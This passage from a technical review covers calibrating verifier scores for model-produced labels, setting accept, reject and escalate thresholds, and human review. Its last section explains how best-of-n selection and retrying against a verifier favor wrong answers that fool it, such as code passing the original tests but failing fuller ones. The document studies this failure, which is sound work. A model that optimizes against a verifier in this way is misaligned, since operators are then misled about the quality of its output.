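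Xia and colleagues conclude that Platt scaling doesn't generalize to scores like BERT's, but their result is weak evidence against the method itself. Nearly all the scores fell in one bin, so an ECE of 0.236 means the average score was far from the share of right answers. A well-fitted Platt map should bring the two close together, so either the fit was poor or the validation answers differed from the test answers.

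The same experiment also shows that better calibration does not guarantee better ranking. BERT was far better calibrated than Llama's own probabilities, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.72.

### Correcting for a new base rate

A mapping from verifier scores to probabilities that was fitted on one labeler's output can be wrong for another's, even if the verifier hasn't changed. Suppose a labeler is right 60% of the time, and the verifier gives a certain middling score to 10% of the right labels and 15% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 labels, 60 right ones and 60 wrong ones get this score, so a label with this score has a 0.5 probability of being right. If a second labeler is right 90% of the time, and its right and wrong labels get this score at the same rates, then 90 right labels and 15 wrong ones get it, and the probability is 90/105, or about 0.86.

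The operator can make this correction without refitting the map. With b for the base rate,

new odds = old odds × (b_new / (1 − b_new)) / (b_old / (1 − b_old)).

A rise in the base rate from 60% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9 / 1.5, or 6, so a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.60, 0.5 becomes 0.86, and 0.8 becomes 0.96. In Platt scaling, the only change is to add ln 6, or 1.79, to the intercept c. The operator needs only enough hand-checked labels to estimate the new base rate, which takes fewer than fitting a new map from scores to probabilities.

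One method needs no new hand-checked labels. The operator guesses the base rate, corrects every score with that guess, and uses the average corrected score as the next guess, repeating until the guess stops changing. Afrin and Shihab include this method in their comparison.

Both corrections assume that the score distributions for right and wrong labels stay the same when the labeler changes. This assumption tends to fail when the new labeler is stronger, because its errors are more plausible and get higher scores. For example, Qwen2.5-72B missed far more of Qwen3-32B's errors than of Llama 3.1 8B's. The table extends the invented example to labels with top scores, using 1,000 labels from each labeler.

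| | 60% right | 90% right, same score distributions | 90% right, more plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling scores, right and wrong | 60 and 60 | 90 and 15 | 90 and 20 |
| Probability of being right | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Top scores, right and wrong | 240 and 20 | 360 and 5 | 360 and 30 |
| Probability of being right | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

In the last column, 30% of wrong labels get top scores instead of 5%. The corrected map gives top-scoring labels a 0.99 probability of being correct, so the operator expects about one error in 73, but there is actually one in 13. A top score is no more trustworthy than it was with the weaker labeler, even though the new labeler makes a quarter as many mistakes.

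The operator can't tell from unmarked labels whether the assumption holds. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without some assumption about how correctness relates to the items and scores, no method can guarantee calibration on new data from old labels marked right or wrong and new unmarked ones. For example, two datasets could have identical items and scores, with 75% of the labels right in one and 25% in the other. Any single probability would be off by at least 0.25 for one of them, and the operator can find out which dataset they have only by checking labels by hand.

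### Verifiers and calibration models

*Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a verifier, which judges an answer by the same standard whichever model wrote it, from a calibration model, which predicts how likely a particular model's answer is to be correct. Both can take the same input and return similar-looking numbers.

Distinguishing a verifier from a calibration model is useful, although one system can contain both. If a document checker gives a claim a score of 0.7, the score needn't depend on who made the claim. But a claim with that score is more likely to be true if it comes from a labeler that is usually right. A verifier followed by a map from scores to probabilities, fitted to one labeler's output, is in effect a calibration model for that labeler.

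Han and colleagues trained calibration models on the labeler's repeated attempts. If 7 of 10 attempts at a question succeeded, the target confidence for that question was 0.7. They argue against copying confidence scores from a more advanced model, because the advanced model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily match the labeler's. This fits the earlier results for surrogate confidence, in which Llama 2's probabilities helped rank GPT-4's answers but were poorly calibrated for them.

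The mapping from verifier scores to probabilities may not need to be refitted after small changes to the labeler. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate calibrator alongside a labeler and applied it to versions of the labeler from other stages of training. Across six combinations, AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 and ECE between 0.09 and 0.12. Results were less consistent when the labeler had been trained for longer with another method.

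Xia and colleagues compared BERT scorers trained on one labeler's answers with scorers trained on several labelers' answers together. Which did better depended on the training loss, so the extra data from other labelers can sometimes make up for being less specific to the one labeler.

### Probes that read a judge's hidden state

The methods so far only adjust a score that the verifier has already produced. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, December 2025) instead estimates confidence from the judge model's internal state. The judge compares two responses, reasons about them and picks the better one. A linear probe reads the judge's hidden state, a long list of numbers, at the last token in one of the model's middle layers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate the probability that the judge's verdict is right.

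Each probe was trained on 4,000 marked verdicts by minimizing the Brier score, and the judge was left unchanged. Half of the examples came from questions with right and wrong answers and half from human preferences. The probe was compared with the judge's stated confidence and with two measures of how often the judge gave the same verdict over ten runs. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) for a judge based on Llama 70B. The probe's training data came from the same collection as the first benchmark but not the other two.

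| Source of confidence | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Self-consistency, ten runs | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Majority vote, ten runs | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe was much better calibrated on the first two benchmarks, and it needed one run of the judge instead of ten. On RewardBench it was worse than all three alternatives. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe is conservative, so its scores are too low on easy questions, and they suggest this caution could be desirable in medicine or law.

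The result also looks like a base-rate problem. The Llama 70B judge was right on 60% to 75% of the questions in PPE Correctness, depending on the part, but on 89% in RewardBench. If its accuracy was 65% in the training data, correcting for the base rate would raise a probe score of 0.70 to 0.91 on RewardBench. A few dozen verdicts marked right or wrong might remove much of the error, if the score distributions are similar enough.

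The probe could be well calibrated and still do a poor job of separating good verdicts from bad ones. Across seven judges on JudgeBench, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. For the Llama 8B judge, the probe had the lowest ECE of the four methods (0.119), but its AUROC was 0.52, almost chance.

The choice of loss seemed to matter a lot. In a separate comparison, using Llama 70B on PPE Correctness, ECE was 0.037 when the probe was trained with the Brier score and 0.150 with the more common log loss. This is surprising, because both losses reward accurate probabilities. Radharapu and colleagues describe using the probe's raw output, clipped to between 0 and 1, as the confidence. But a probe trained with log loss normally outputs log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 0.5, so if they read both kinds of probe the same way, the comparison was unfair to log loss.

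Probes need access to hidden states, which in practice means an open-weight verifier, and retraining the verifier may require a new probe. The probe estimates the probability that the verifier's verdict is correct, so an operator who wants the probability that the label is correct has to subtract the estimate from 1 when the verifier rejects the label. If the probe gives a rejection a 0.8 chance of being correct, the label has a 0.2 chance of being correct.

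### A trust score built on databases

In the July 2026 study of chemistry and materials reasoning, four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, answered prompts about compounds and their properties. A program extracted claims it could check, such as a molecular formula, and the trust score was the share of checked claims that passed. This score was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence (0.093 against 0.139 on 958 items). The models stated an average confidence of 0.87 and were right 83% of the time.

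The verifier in this study combined simple rules about the form of a claim, which settled 41% of the checks, with lookups in chemical and materials databases, which settled the rest. It is not a language model, so it isn't a weaker model in the usual sense. It couldn't answer the prompts, but its databases contained the correct values for many claims. The result supports checking labels against outside evidence where it exists, but doesn't support using a weaker model's opinion to calibrate a stronger one.

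For molecular formulas, the checker caught 92% of the wrong claims, while a frontier model judging without tools caught 71%. But 51% of the checker's flags were justified, compared with 86% of the judge's. For formation energies, a measure of a compound's stability, the checker caught 31% of the errors, while the judge caught 53%.

The gap in calibration might also be smaller in practice, because the researchers applied Platt scaling to the trust score but not to the stated confidence, which could have improved as well. Most answers contained only a few claims that the program could check, so the trust score took few distinct values and many answers tied.

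### When the data changes

A calibration map can fail on new data even if the labeler and verifier stay the same. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted Platt maps to P(True) scores from Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of math questions. If the maps use log-odds, as is usual, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.84 on one set, 0.83 on another and only 0.38 on the third.

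Afrin and Shihab fitted maps from verifier scores to probabilities on one task and applied them to another. They ran 1,176 such transfers, using 13 verifiers, two labelers and eight kinds of task, from math to summarization. The difference in the labeler's accuracy between the two tasks was a poor predictor of failure, with a correlation of 0.25 for the first labeler and 0.09 for the second. The labelers had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and most of the verifiers were larger, so this isn't a test of weak verifiers. Each test set also had only 24 items.

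A better check is to compare the average mapped score on the new data with the share of labels that people find correct in a random sample. The average calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between the two. If the scores average 0.90 and 78% of the sampled labels are correct, the average calibration error is at least 0.12, apart from sampling error. Matching averages don't prove that the map is good, because scores that are too high for some labels can offset scores that are too low for others.

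Sometimes only the mix of items has changed. Suppose half the reviews in the hand-checked sample are long, but 90% of the new ones are. If the verifier's scores are as reliable as before within each group, the operator can refit the map with a weight of 1.8 on each long review and 0.2 on each short one. However, 100 labels weighted this way give only about as much information as 61 unweighted ones. The right weights are also hard to find when the change is less obvious than length. Afrin and Shihab's weighting worked on artificial shifts but failed between real tasks, where they estimated the weights from the words in the questions.

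### Good averages and bad groups

Calibration errors that cancel out overall often come from different kinds of label. Suppose the verifier gives a score of 0.8 to 100 "positive" labels, of which 95 are right, and to 100 "negative" labels, of which 65 are right. Overall, 80% are right, so the score looks calibrated. But an operator who trusts it gets seven times as many wrong negative labels as wrong positive ones.

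The probe for Llama 70B, for example, had an ECE of 0.025 on PPE Correctness as a whole but 0.072 on its graduate-level science questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' confidence in their own answers was too high on hard tasks and too low on the easiest ones. A map fitted to a mixture of hard and easy tasks can be wrong for both kinds even if it is right on average.

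One solution is to fit a separate map for each class, but a rare class may have too few hand-checked labels. A compromise, which Li uses for judges, is to add a term to Platt scaling for each group:

p = σ(a × log-odds(s) + c + d_group).

All the groups share *a*, so each additional group needs only enough labels to estimate how far its scores are off overall. In the example, *d* would be positive for "positive" labels and negative for "negative" ones. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) goes further by adjusting scores within groups of questions and then measuring calibration for each topic.

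### Mistakes in the hand-checked sample

The map can only be as good as the marks it learns from. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 14% of labels, equally often for right and wrong ones. Among labels that are 95% likely to be right, the reviewers will then mark only about 82% as right (0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14). Among labels that are 10% likely to be right, they will mark 21% as right. Random mistakes therefore pull the whole map toward 0.5. An operator who knows the reviewers' error rate e can undo this:

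true share = (marked share − e) / (1 − 2e).

The correction doesn't work if reviewers make the same mistakes as the models. If reviewers also misread "disappointing" in the film review, they mark the wrong label as right, and the map gives such labels too high a probability. This is a particular risk when a model does the marking. Xia and colleagues had a language model decide which answers were right, so they were partly calibrating scores to that model's judgments.

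Official reference data can also be unsuitable for the purpose. In the materials study, a first comparison found 116 apparent errors in the models' figures for band gaps, which determine how a material conducts electricity, but 107 of those figures were correct. The models had given values measured in experiments, while the database contained calculated values, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. In a test on physical constants, about 23 of 29 apparent errors arose because the software misread numbers in scientific notation. A calibration map fitted to either set of marks would have given correct answers scores that were far too low.

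Hao and colleagues suggest finding mistaken reference labels by flagging a label for rechecking when two models both disagree with it and both have high calibrated confidence. This works only if the two models don't share a misconception.

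## Setting thresholds for accepting, rejecting and escalating labels

The simplest policy is for the operator to keep the labels the verifier scores above a single threshold and send the rest to a person. A policy with two thresholds can be cheaper, because the operator pays for an expensive check only on the labels that score between them. A threshold chosen on a small sample often lets through more errors than the operator intended. Passing a label to a second checker helps only if that checker does better than the first on the labels it receives.

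### One threshold, read from a table

Autolabel prints a table of results at different thresholds, and the operator picks a row and applies its threshold to the rest of the data. In Refuel's example of 100 texts with marked names, keeping only labels that scored above about 2.207 raised F1 from 0.885 to 0.95 and left 79% of the texts with an accepted label.

The F1 of 0.95 is very uncertain because it comes from only 79 accepted labels. F1 isn't the share of labels that are correct, but as a rough approximation, 0.95 would mean that 75 of the 79 were correct. If the true error rate above the threshold were 11%, a sample of 79 would still contain four or fewer errors about one time in 20. The accepted labels could therefore be only 89% correct, which is hardly better than having no threshold.

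Choosing the threshold from the same table adds another problem. Each row's result is partly luck, so an operator who picks the lowest threshold that reaches 95% will tend to pick one with a lucky result. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured how often thresholds chosen this way miss their target. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge which of two summaries, or which of two chatbot answers, people preferred. Using 500 items with human verdicts, they found the lowest threshold at which the model met a target for agreement with people, then applied it to the remaining items. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the threshold missed the target in 52.5% of splits on summaries and 45.6% on chatbot answers.

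A failure rate near one half makes sense because the method stops where the error in the sample reaches the limit, and the true error at that point is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

### Adding a margin for bad luck

The remedy is to require an upper bound on the error, not just the observed error, to meet the target. If k of the n labels above a threshold are wrong in the hand-checked sample,

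upper bound = the largest r for which P(k or fewer errors in n labels, if each is wrong with probability r) ≥ δ.

With δ = 0.1, the bound falls below the true error rate in at most one sample in ten. The table shows how many accepted labels a sample needs to establish an error rate of at most 5% this way.

| Errors among the accepted labels | Accepted labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
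| 2 | 105 |
| 4 | 158 |

Four errors in 158 labels is an error rate of 2.5%, so the sample's error rate has to be about half the target. The Autolabel example has four errors in 79 labels, or 5.1%, which is much too high.

Jung and colleagues start at a high threshold and lower it step by step, stopping before the bound exceeds the target. Testing many thresholds in this order doesn't add to the risk, because the final threshold is too low only if the procedure passed the first threshold whose true error rate was over the target, which happens at most one time in ten. For a 5% target, the starting threshold has to leave at least 45 labels. With fewer, the procedure fails at the first step even if there are no errors.

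Jung and colleagues used this bound with Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo as judges, in that order. The system sent an item to the next judge when the current judge's confidence was too low, and gave no verdict if GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was also too low. It met its agreement target in about 91% of the splits on both kinds of data. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement, it gave a verdict on 63% of the items, and GPT-4 Turbo made only 17.5% of those verdicts. The three models are now out of date, but the bound doesn't depend on which models produce the verdicts.

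The system saved less than one might expect from that 17.5%. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times with different examples to get better confidence scores, and the system then cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every item. With one prompt per judge, it cost 66% as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo and covered 61% of the items.

The method also assumes that labels with higher scores are more often right. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this can fail when a judge chooses among many responses. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the higher one gave lower agreement with people. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with 20. Random scores would give about 50%. To address this, they have the judge shortlist candidates, and they accept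 its choice only if it clearly beats the others on the list. An operator with dozens of categories may have the same problem, although the researchers tested only choices among written responses.

An operator should also decide which error rate to limit. *Trust or Escalate* limits errors among the accepted labels. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) limits errors in the finished dataset, in which experts label every item that the model is unsure about. If the model labels 80% of the items and the experts make no mistakes, a 5% limit for the whole dataset allows an error rate of 6.25% among the model's labels, so the threshold for accepting them can be lower than if the 5% limit applied to those labels alone.

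### Calibrated scores can still be hard to separate

In threshold-based auto-labeling, people label a small batch of items and a model trains on them. The system accepts the model's labels where its confidence is above a threshold, removes those items, and repeats with the rest. Amazon's commercial product SageMaker Ground Truth works this way.

In *Pearls from Pebbles*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could accept more labels by recalibrating the model's scores. They used a small image classifier that was right 55% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and allowed at most 5% errors among the accepted labels.

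| Scores | Coverage | Errors among accepted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own | 2.9% | 10% |
| After temperature scaling | 4.9% | 14% |
| Colander, the researchers' method | 50% | 3.4% |

Temperature scaling lowered the scores of both right and wrong labels, so the two sets of scores still overlapped. Colander instead trains a small network on the outputs of the classifier's last two layers. Its training rewards scores that let many labels past the threshold and penalizes errors among those labels. Both methods used the same 500 marked items, so the difference came from what they optimized. The comparison covers only one round with a poor classifier. A language-model verifier may start with much better scores, so an operator may see a smaller gain.

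Vishwakarma and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class and add a safety margin to the observed error e:

margin = C × √(e × (1 − e)), where C is a constant the operator chooses.

This margin is zero when the sample contains no errors, even if it contains only three labels. The bound that Jung and colleagues use would require at least 45 labels for a 5% target, so it is safer for rare classes.

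Separate thresholds for different types of label are useful because the same cutoff can affect them very differently. *RadAnnotate* (2026) has a model mark terms in radiology reports. For anatomical terms, a threshold of 0.74 raised precision, the share of marked terms that were right, from 90.3% to 94.1%, and coverage was still 87%. For findings reported as present, raising the threshold from 0.36 to 0.91 increased precision from 92.7% to 97.8%, but coverage fell from 99% to 65%.

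### Two thresholds and the price of a check

A single threshold can treat a score of 0.05 the same as one of 0.75. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues add a second threshold in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (February 2026). Their system accepts labels with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to a more resource-intensive check, which they assume is always right.

They prove that two thresholds are the best possible policy if the scores are calibrated. Let a costly check have a price of 1, and let w be the score and b the base rate. The penalties λ₁ and λ₂ apply to the share of wrong labels accepted and the share of right labels rejected. The lowest achievable cost per label is then

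average of min(1, λ₁ × (1 − w) / (1 − b), λ₂ × w / b).

The three terms are the expected losses from checking, accepting and rejecting a label, and the best policy chooses the action with the smallest loss. Suppose b is 0.8, λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 4. Accepting a wrong label is then as bad as making ten checks (2 / 0.2), and rejecting a right one is as bad as making five (4 / 0.8).

| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best action |
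|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 1 | accept |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 1 | check |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | reject |

Accepting a label has a lower expected loss than checking it when the verifier's score is above 0.9, and rejecting it has a lower expected loss than checking when the score is below 0.2. If mistakes do little harm, no range of scores is left between the two thresholds, so checking is never the best choice. This happens, for example, if each kind of mistake is only 1.5 times as bad as a check.

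The formula shows why calibration matters. If labels with a score of 0.95 were right only 80% of the time, accepting one would cost 2 on average, and the operator should have checked it instead at a cost of 1. Recalibrating the scores can fix this. But the scores also have to be decisive. A constant verifier like the one described earlier would give every label 0.8 here, so the best policy would be to check everything, at a cost of 1 per label. Another verifier might give 0.98 to 80% of the labels and 0.08 to the rest. Its average score is the same, but the operator can accept the first group and reject the second without any checks, and the expected cost of mistakes is 0.24 per label.

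Automatic rejection makes sense only if the operator can do without the label or get another one. If every item in the dataset needs a label, a rejected item has to go to a person anyway, so the lower threshold has no use. *HyPAC* (2026) also uses pairs of thresholds, to divide labeling between language models and people. It searches for the pair with the lowest total cost that keeps the error below a target.

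### Thresholds that move as labels arrive

An operator may not have a calibrated verifier or a marked sample, and the data may change over time. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as it goes. The operator chooses α, the largest acceptable share of wrong labels to accept without a check, and β, the largest acceptable share of right labels to reject without one. For each label, the algorithm

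1. sends it to the costly check if its score is between the thresholds;
2. accepts it if the score is above the upper threshold, except that it sends a random few of these labels to the costly check;
3. rejects it if the score is below the lower threshold, with the same random exceptions;
4. moves the thresholds if the label went to the costly check.

When the check finds that a label is wrong, the upper threshold changes by

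η × (a − α) / q,

where a is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 if not, q was the chance that the label would be checked, and η sets the size of the steps. A similar rule moves the lower threshold whenever the check finds a right label.

Suppose α is 0.1, η is 0.001 and q is 0.1, so the algorithm checks one in ten of the labels above the upper threshold. Of 100 wrong labels, 10 score above the threshold and 90 fall in the middle. The random checks find about one of the 10. Dividing by q makes that one error count as ten, so it raises the threshold by 0.009. Each of the 90 lowers the threshold by 0.0001, which also adds up to 0.009. The threshold therefore stays where it is when 10% of wrong labels are above it.

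Without random checks, the algorithm could fail and never correct itself. If a new labeler makes more plausible errors and the verifier gives nearly all of them top scores, every label passes and none is escalated for checking, so the threshold never moves. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) also uses random review, in a system where pathologists label cells and a model proposes each label. It aims to accept some proposals without review while still controlling the long-run error rate.

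The guarantee of Kiyani and colleagues holds for any sequence of labels, but it is loose. With η at 0.05 and one random check in ten, their formula, at 90% confidence, allows the share of wrong labels that are accepted to exceed α by about 0.09 even after 10,000 wrong labels. A labeler that is right 95% of the time would take 200,000 labels to make that many errors. The measured rates were much closer to their targets. With α and β at 0.05, both rates were 0.047 on the hardest math problems and about 0.054 on Sudoku.

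The number of wrong labels accepted depends on the labeler's accuracy as well as on α. An α of 0.15 allows up to 15 wrong labels per 1,000 to pass unchecked if the labeler is right 90% of the time, but up to 75 if it is right half the time.

In the experiments, GPT-4o mini solved the problems and DeepSeek-Chat scored its work. Kiyani and colleagues call DeepSeek-Chat the weak verifier because it is cheaper and noisier than the costly check, not because it is less capable than GPT-4o mini. The costly check used the answer key. For four-by-four Sudoku, a program compared each move with the solution. The table shows some of the results.

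| Policy | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| α and β at 0.01 | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| α and β at 0.05 | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| α and β at 0.10 | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap scores only | 33.6% | 0 |

The first few checks helped the most. Going from no checks to 1.24 per puzzle solved 5.4% more of the puzzles, while going from 2.06 to 5.32 solved only 2.1% more.

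The savings were smaller on the hardest of the five levels of math problems. The system reached 60% accuracy with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, while checking every answer gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks. The verifier's scores were less decisive on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 on the easy ones.

### Escalating to a stronger judge

Escalated items often go to another model, which can also be wrong. Suppose a first model labels 1,000 items and gets 850 right. The operator escalates the 300 lowest-scoring labels, 200 of which are right, and replaces them with a second model's labels. If the second model gets 240 of the 300 right, the total rises to 890. If it gets only 195 right, because the same items are hard for both models, the total falls to 845. The second model's accuracy on the other 700 items doesn't affect the total.

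*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets the confidence threshold at the large model's overall accuracy, which was 0.69 on the main set of math problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered first and gave its own confidence, so there was no separate verifier. When its confidence was below the threshold, a 32-billion-parameter version answered instead. The system escalated 60% of the problems. It was 67.5% accurate, compared with 69.0% for the large model alone, and cost only 6.7% less. The threshold is probably too high, because the large model is likely to be less accurate than 69% on problems where the small model has low confidence.

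The small model also needed training to score its confidence. A version trained only to answer correctly stated a confidence below the threshold, and so escalated, on just 1% of the problems. The system's accuracy was 57.6%.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a fast judge model called JEV gives the final verdict when its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise a stronger judge decides without seeing JEV's verdict. Showing the stronger judge that verdict would give it more information, but would also make its errors depend on JEV's.

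*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested similar pairs of judges on nine sets of human ratings. On seven of them, a pair could match the best language-model judge for less than half its cost, and in one case for 5.6%. Gains in accuracy were harder to get. The best pair of more expensive judges beat the best single judge in the same comparison by 3.7 percentage points, but only because that judge was weak on the dataset. Compared with the best single judge at any price, the pair scored 1.4 points lower with a threshold chosen on the test items and 3.0 points lower with thresholds chosen on other items. The 3.0-point gap is the relevant one for an operator, who can't choose a threshold using labels that nobody has checked.

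*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises against escalation if the first model is less than 60% accurate, and warns that escalation helps little if the correlation between the two models' errors is above 80%. These are rough rules. Comparing the two models' accuracy on a marked sample of the low-scoring labels is more reliable.

### Dividing a budget between cheap and costly raters

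Sometimes the operator doesn't need to correct individual labels and only wants to know an average, such as the labeler's accuracy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many labels to send to a costly rater in that case. The cheap rater scores every label. If the costly rater also checks a label, the estimate adds a correction:

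(costly rating − cheap score) / p, where p was the chance of a costly check.

Averaged over all the labels, the corrections remove the cheap rater's bias, however bad it is. But a poor cheap rater makes the estimate noisy. If every label has the same chance of a costly check, the best rate is

p = √( (cheap price / costly price) × E / (V − E) ).

V is the variance of the costly ratings, and E is the average squared difference between the two raters' ratings. For right-or-wrong ratings, V is b × (1 − b) and E is the cheap rater's Brier score.

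Suppose 80% of labels are right, so the variance of label correctness, V, is 0.16. Suppose also that the verifier's Brier score, E, is 0.08 and that it costs a hundredth as much as a person. Then the 
probability of sending a label to a person, p, should be 0.1, and the operator gets the same precision in estimating the share of correct labels for about 60% of the cost of using people alone. If E is nearly as large as V, as it is for a verifier that gives every label 0.8, the verifier's scores are useless and the operator should pay for a human rating every time.

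A better policy can check doubtful labels more often, with probability proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For a calibrated score w, this square root is √(w × (1 − w)), so a label scored 0.5 is about 3.6 times as likely to be checked as one scored 0.98.

In one test, the researchers estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. The cheap rater was a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts. By choosing which comparisons to check, the researchers reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. This case was favorable because they had trained the Gemma model to predict Gemini's verdicts on other comparisons. On most of the data, choosing comparisons was only slightly better than checking at random, because the Gemma model's uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. Random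 checks at a well-chosen rate are therefore a reasonable default.

### When the costly check is a person

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the labels a verifier escalates to them are the hard ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI rater with web search judged the accuracy of each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. Each sentence also received an average of 5.5 ratings from people recruited online.

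| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 0.62 or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI rater overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, so sending those sentences to people raised the total accuracy. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences used to measure accuracy, so the 89.3% is slightly inflated. Other thresholds below 0.74 also raised accuracy.

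An operator who assumed that people are always right would have expected 93.5%. *READY or Not* (2026) examines this assumption for AI agents whose uncertain cases go to human review. Assuming more accurate reviewers allowed a lower threshold, which let through additional, less reliable cases. The system could then fail a test on held-out cases that it had passed with a stricter threshold. An operator should measure reviewers' accuracy on the low-scoring labels before setting the threshold.

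The order of review matters when there isn't enough time to check every flagged label. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) had a model judge translations of sentences into formal logic. In one of its two pipelines, accuracy was 93% where the judge answered "yes", 51% where it answered "no" and 28% where it was undecided, so undecided translations were more likely to be wrong than rejected ones. The paper recommends reviewing translations first if a program can't read the judge's verdict, then the undecided ones, and the "yes" group last.

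Seeing the model's label can also influence reviewers. In the Megagon Labs study, people were more accurate when shown the model's label than when not shown it if the label was right, and less accurate if it was wrong. Using a verifier to choose labels for review makes this problem worse, because it selects the labels most likely to be wrong.

Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of assistance on the low-confidence sentences, and only one clearly improved individual accuracy. Showing people the AI rater's search results and quoted evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI rater had got wrong.

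When people saw evidence and each sentence got several ratings, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and total accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the unaided ratings were from an earlier round and many of the same people may have taken part again. In a later round, unaided people had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the combined system reached 90.3% without giving them any assistance. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

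## What happens when labels are optimized against the verifier

The thresholds and calibration maps described so far assume that the labeler's output doesn't depend on the verifier's scores. That stops being true when an operator generates many labels and keeps the one with the highest score, or trains the labeler to score well. Both methods produce right answers, but also wrong answers that the verifier scores too highly. An operator can also optimize against the verifier accidentally by trying fifty labeling prompts and keeping the one whose labels score best on average.

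### Picking the highest score

Suppose 60% of a labeler's answers to a question are right, and the verifier scores each of them 0.90. Another 39% are wrong and score 0.30. The last 1% are also wrong but score 0.99. This verifier performs very well on ordinary answers. Its AUROC is 0.975, and 98.4% of the answers it accepts at a threshold of 0.8 are right.

Now the labeler answers n times, and the operator keeps the answer with the highest score. That answer is right if none of the n answers fools the verifier and at least one is right:

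P(right) = 0.99^n − 0.39^n.

The table compares this with choosing at random among the answers above the threshold. If no answer passes, the random choice counts as a failure.

| Answers sampled | Highest score is right | Random accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 98.4% |

The first few samples help because they make it likely that at least one answer is right. After about five, each new sample mostly adds another chance to fool the verifier. If the operator checked 200 ordinary answers by hand, only about two would be ones that fool the verifier, so the operator could easily miss the problem.

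*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives general formulas for picking the answer the verifier scores highest and for picking at random among the answers it accepts. With many samples, the first method's accuracy approaches that of answers scored at the very top of the verifier's scale, while the second's approaches the average accuracy of all accepted answers. Either method can be better in practice. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, picking the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge call per answer.

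### Retrying until an answer passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that retrying until the verifier accepts an answer can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its accepted answers that are right. If 80% of a weak model's accepted answers are right, a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will be more accurate, however many times the weak model retries.

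One study tested repeated sampling against a verifier on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests for each problem served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Many of these models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries against the original tests.

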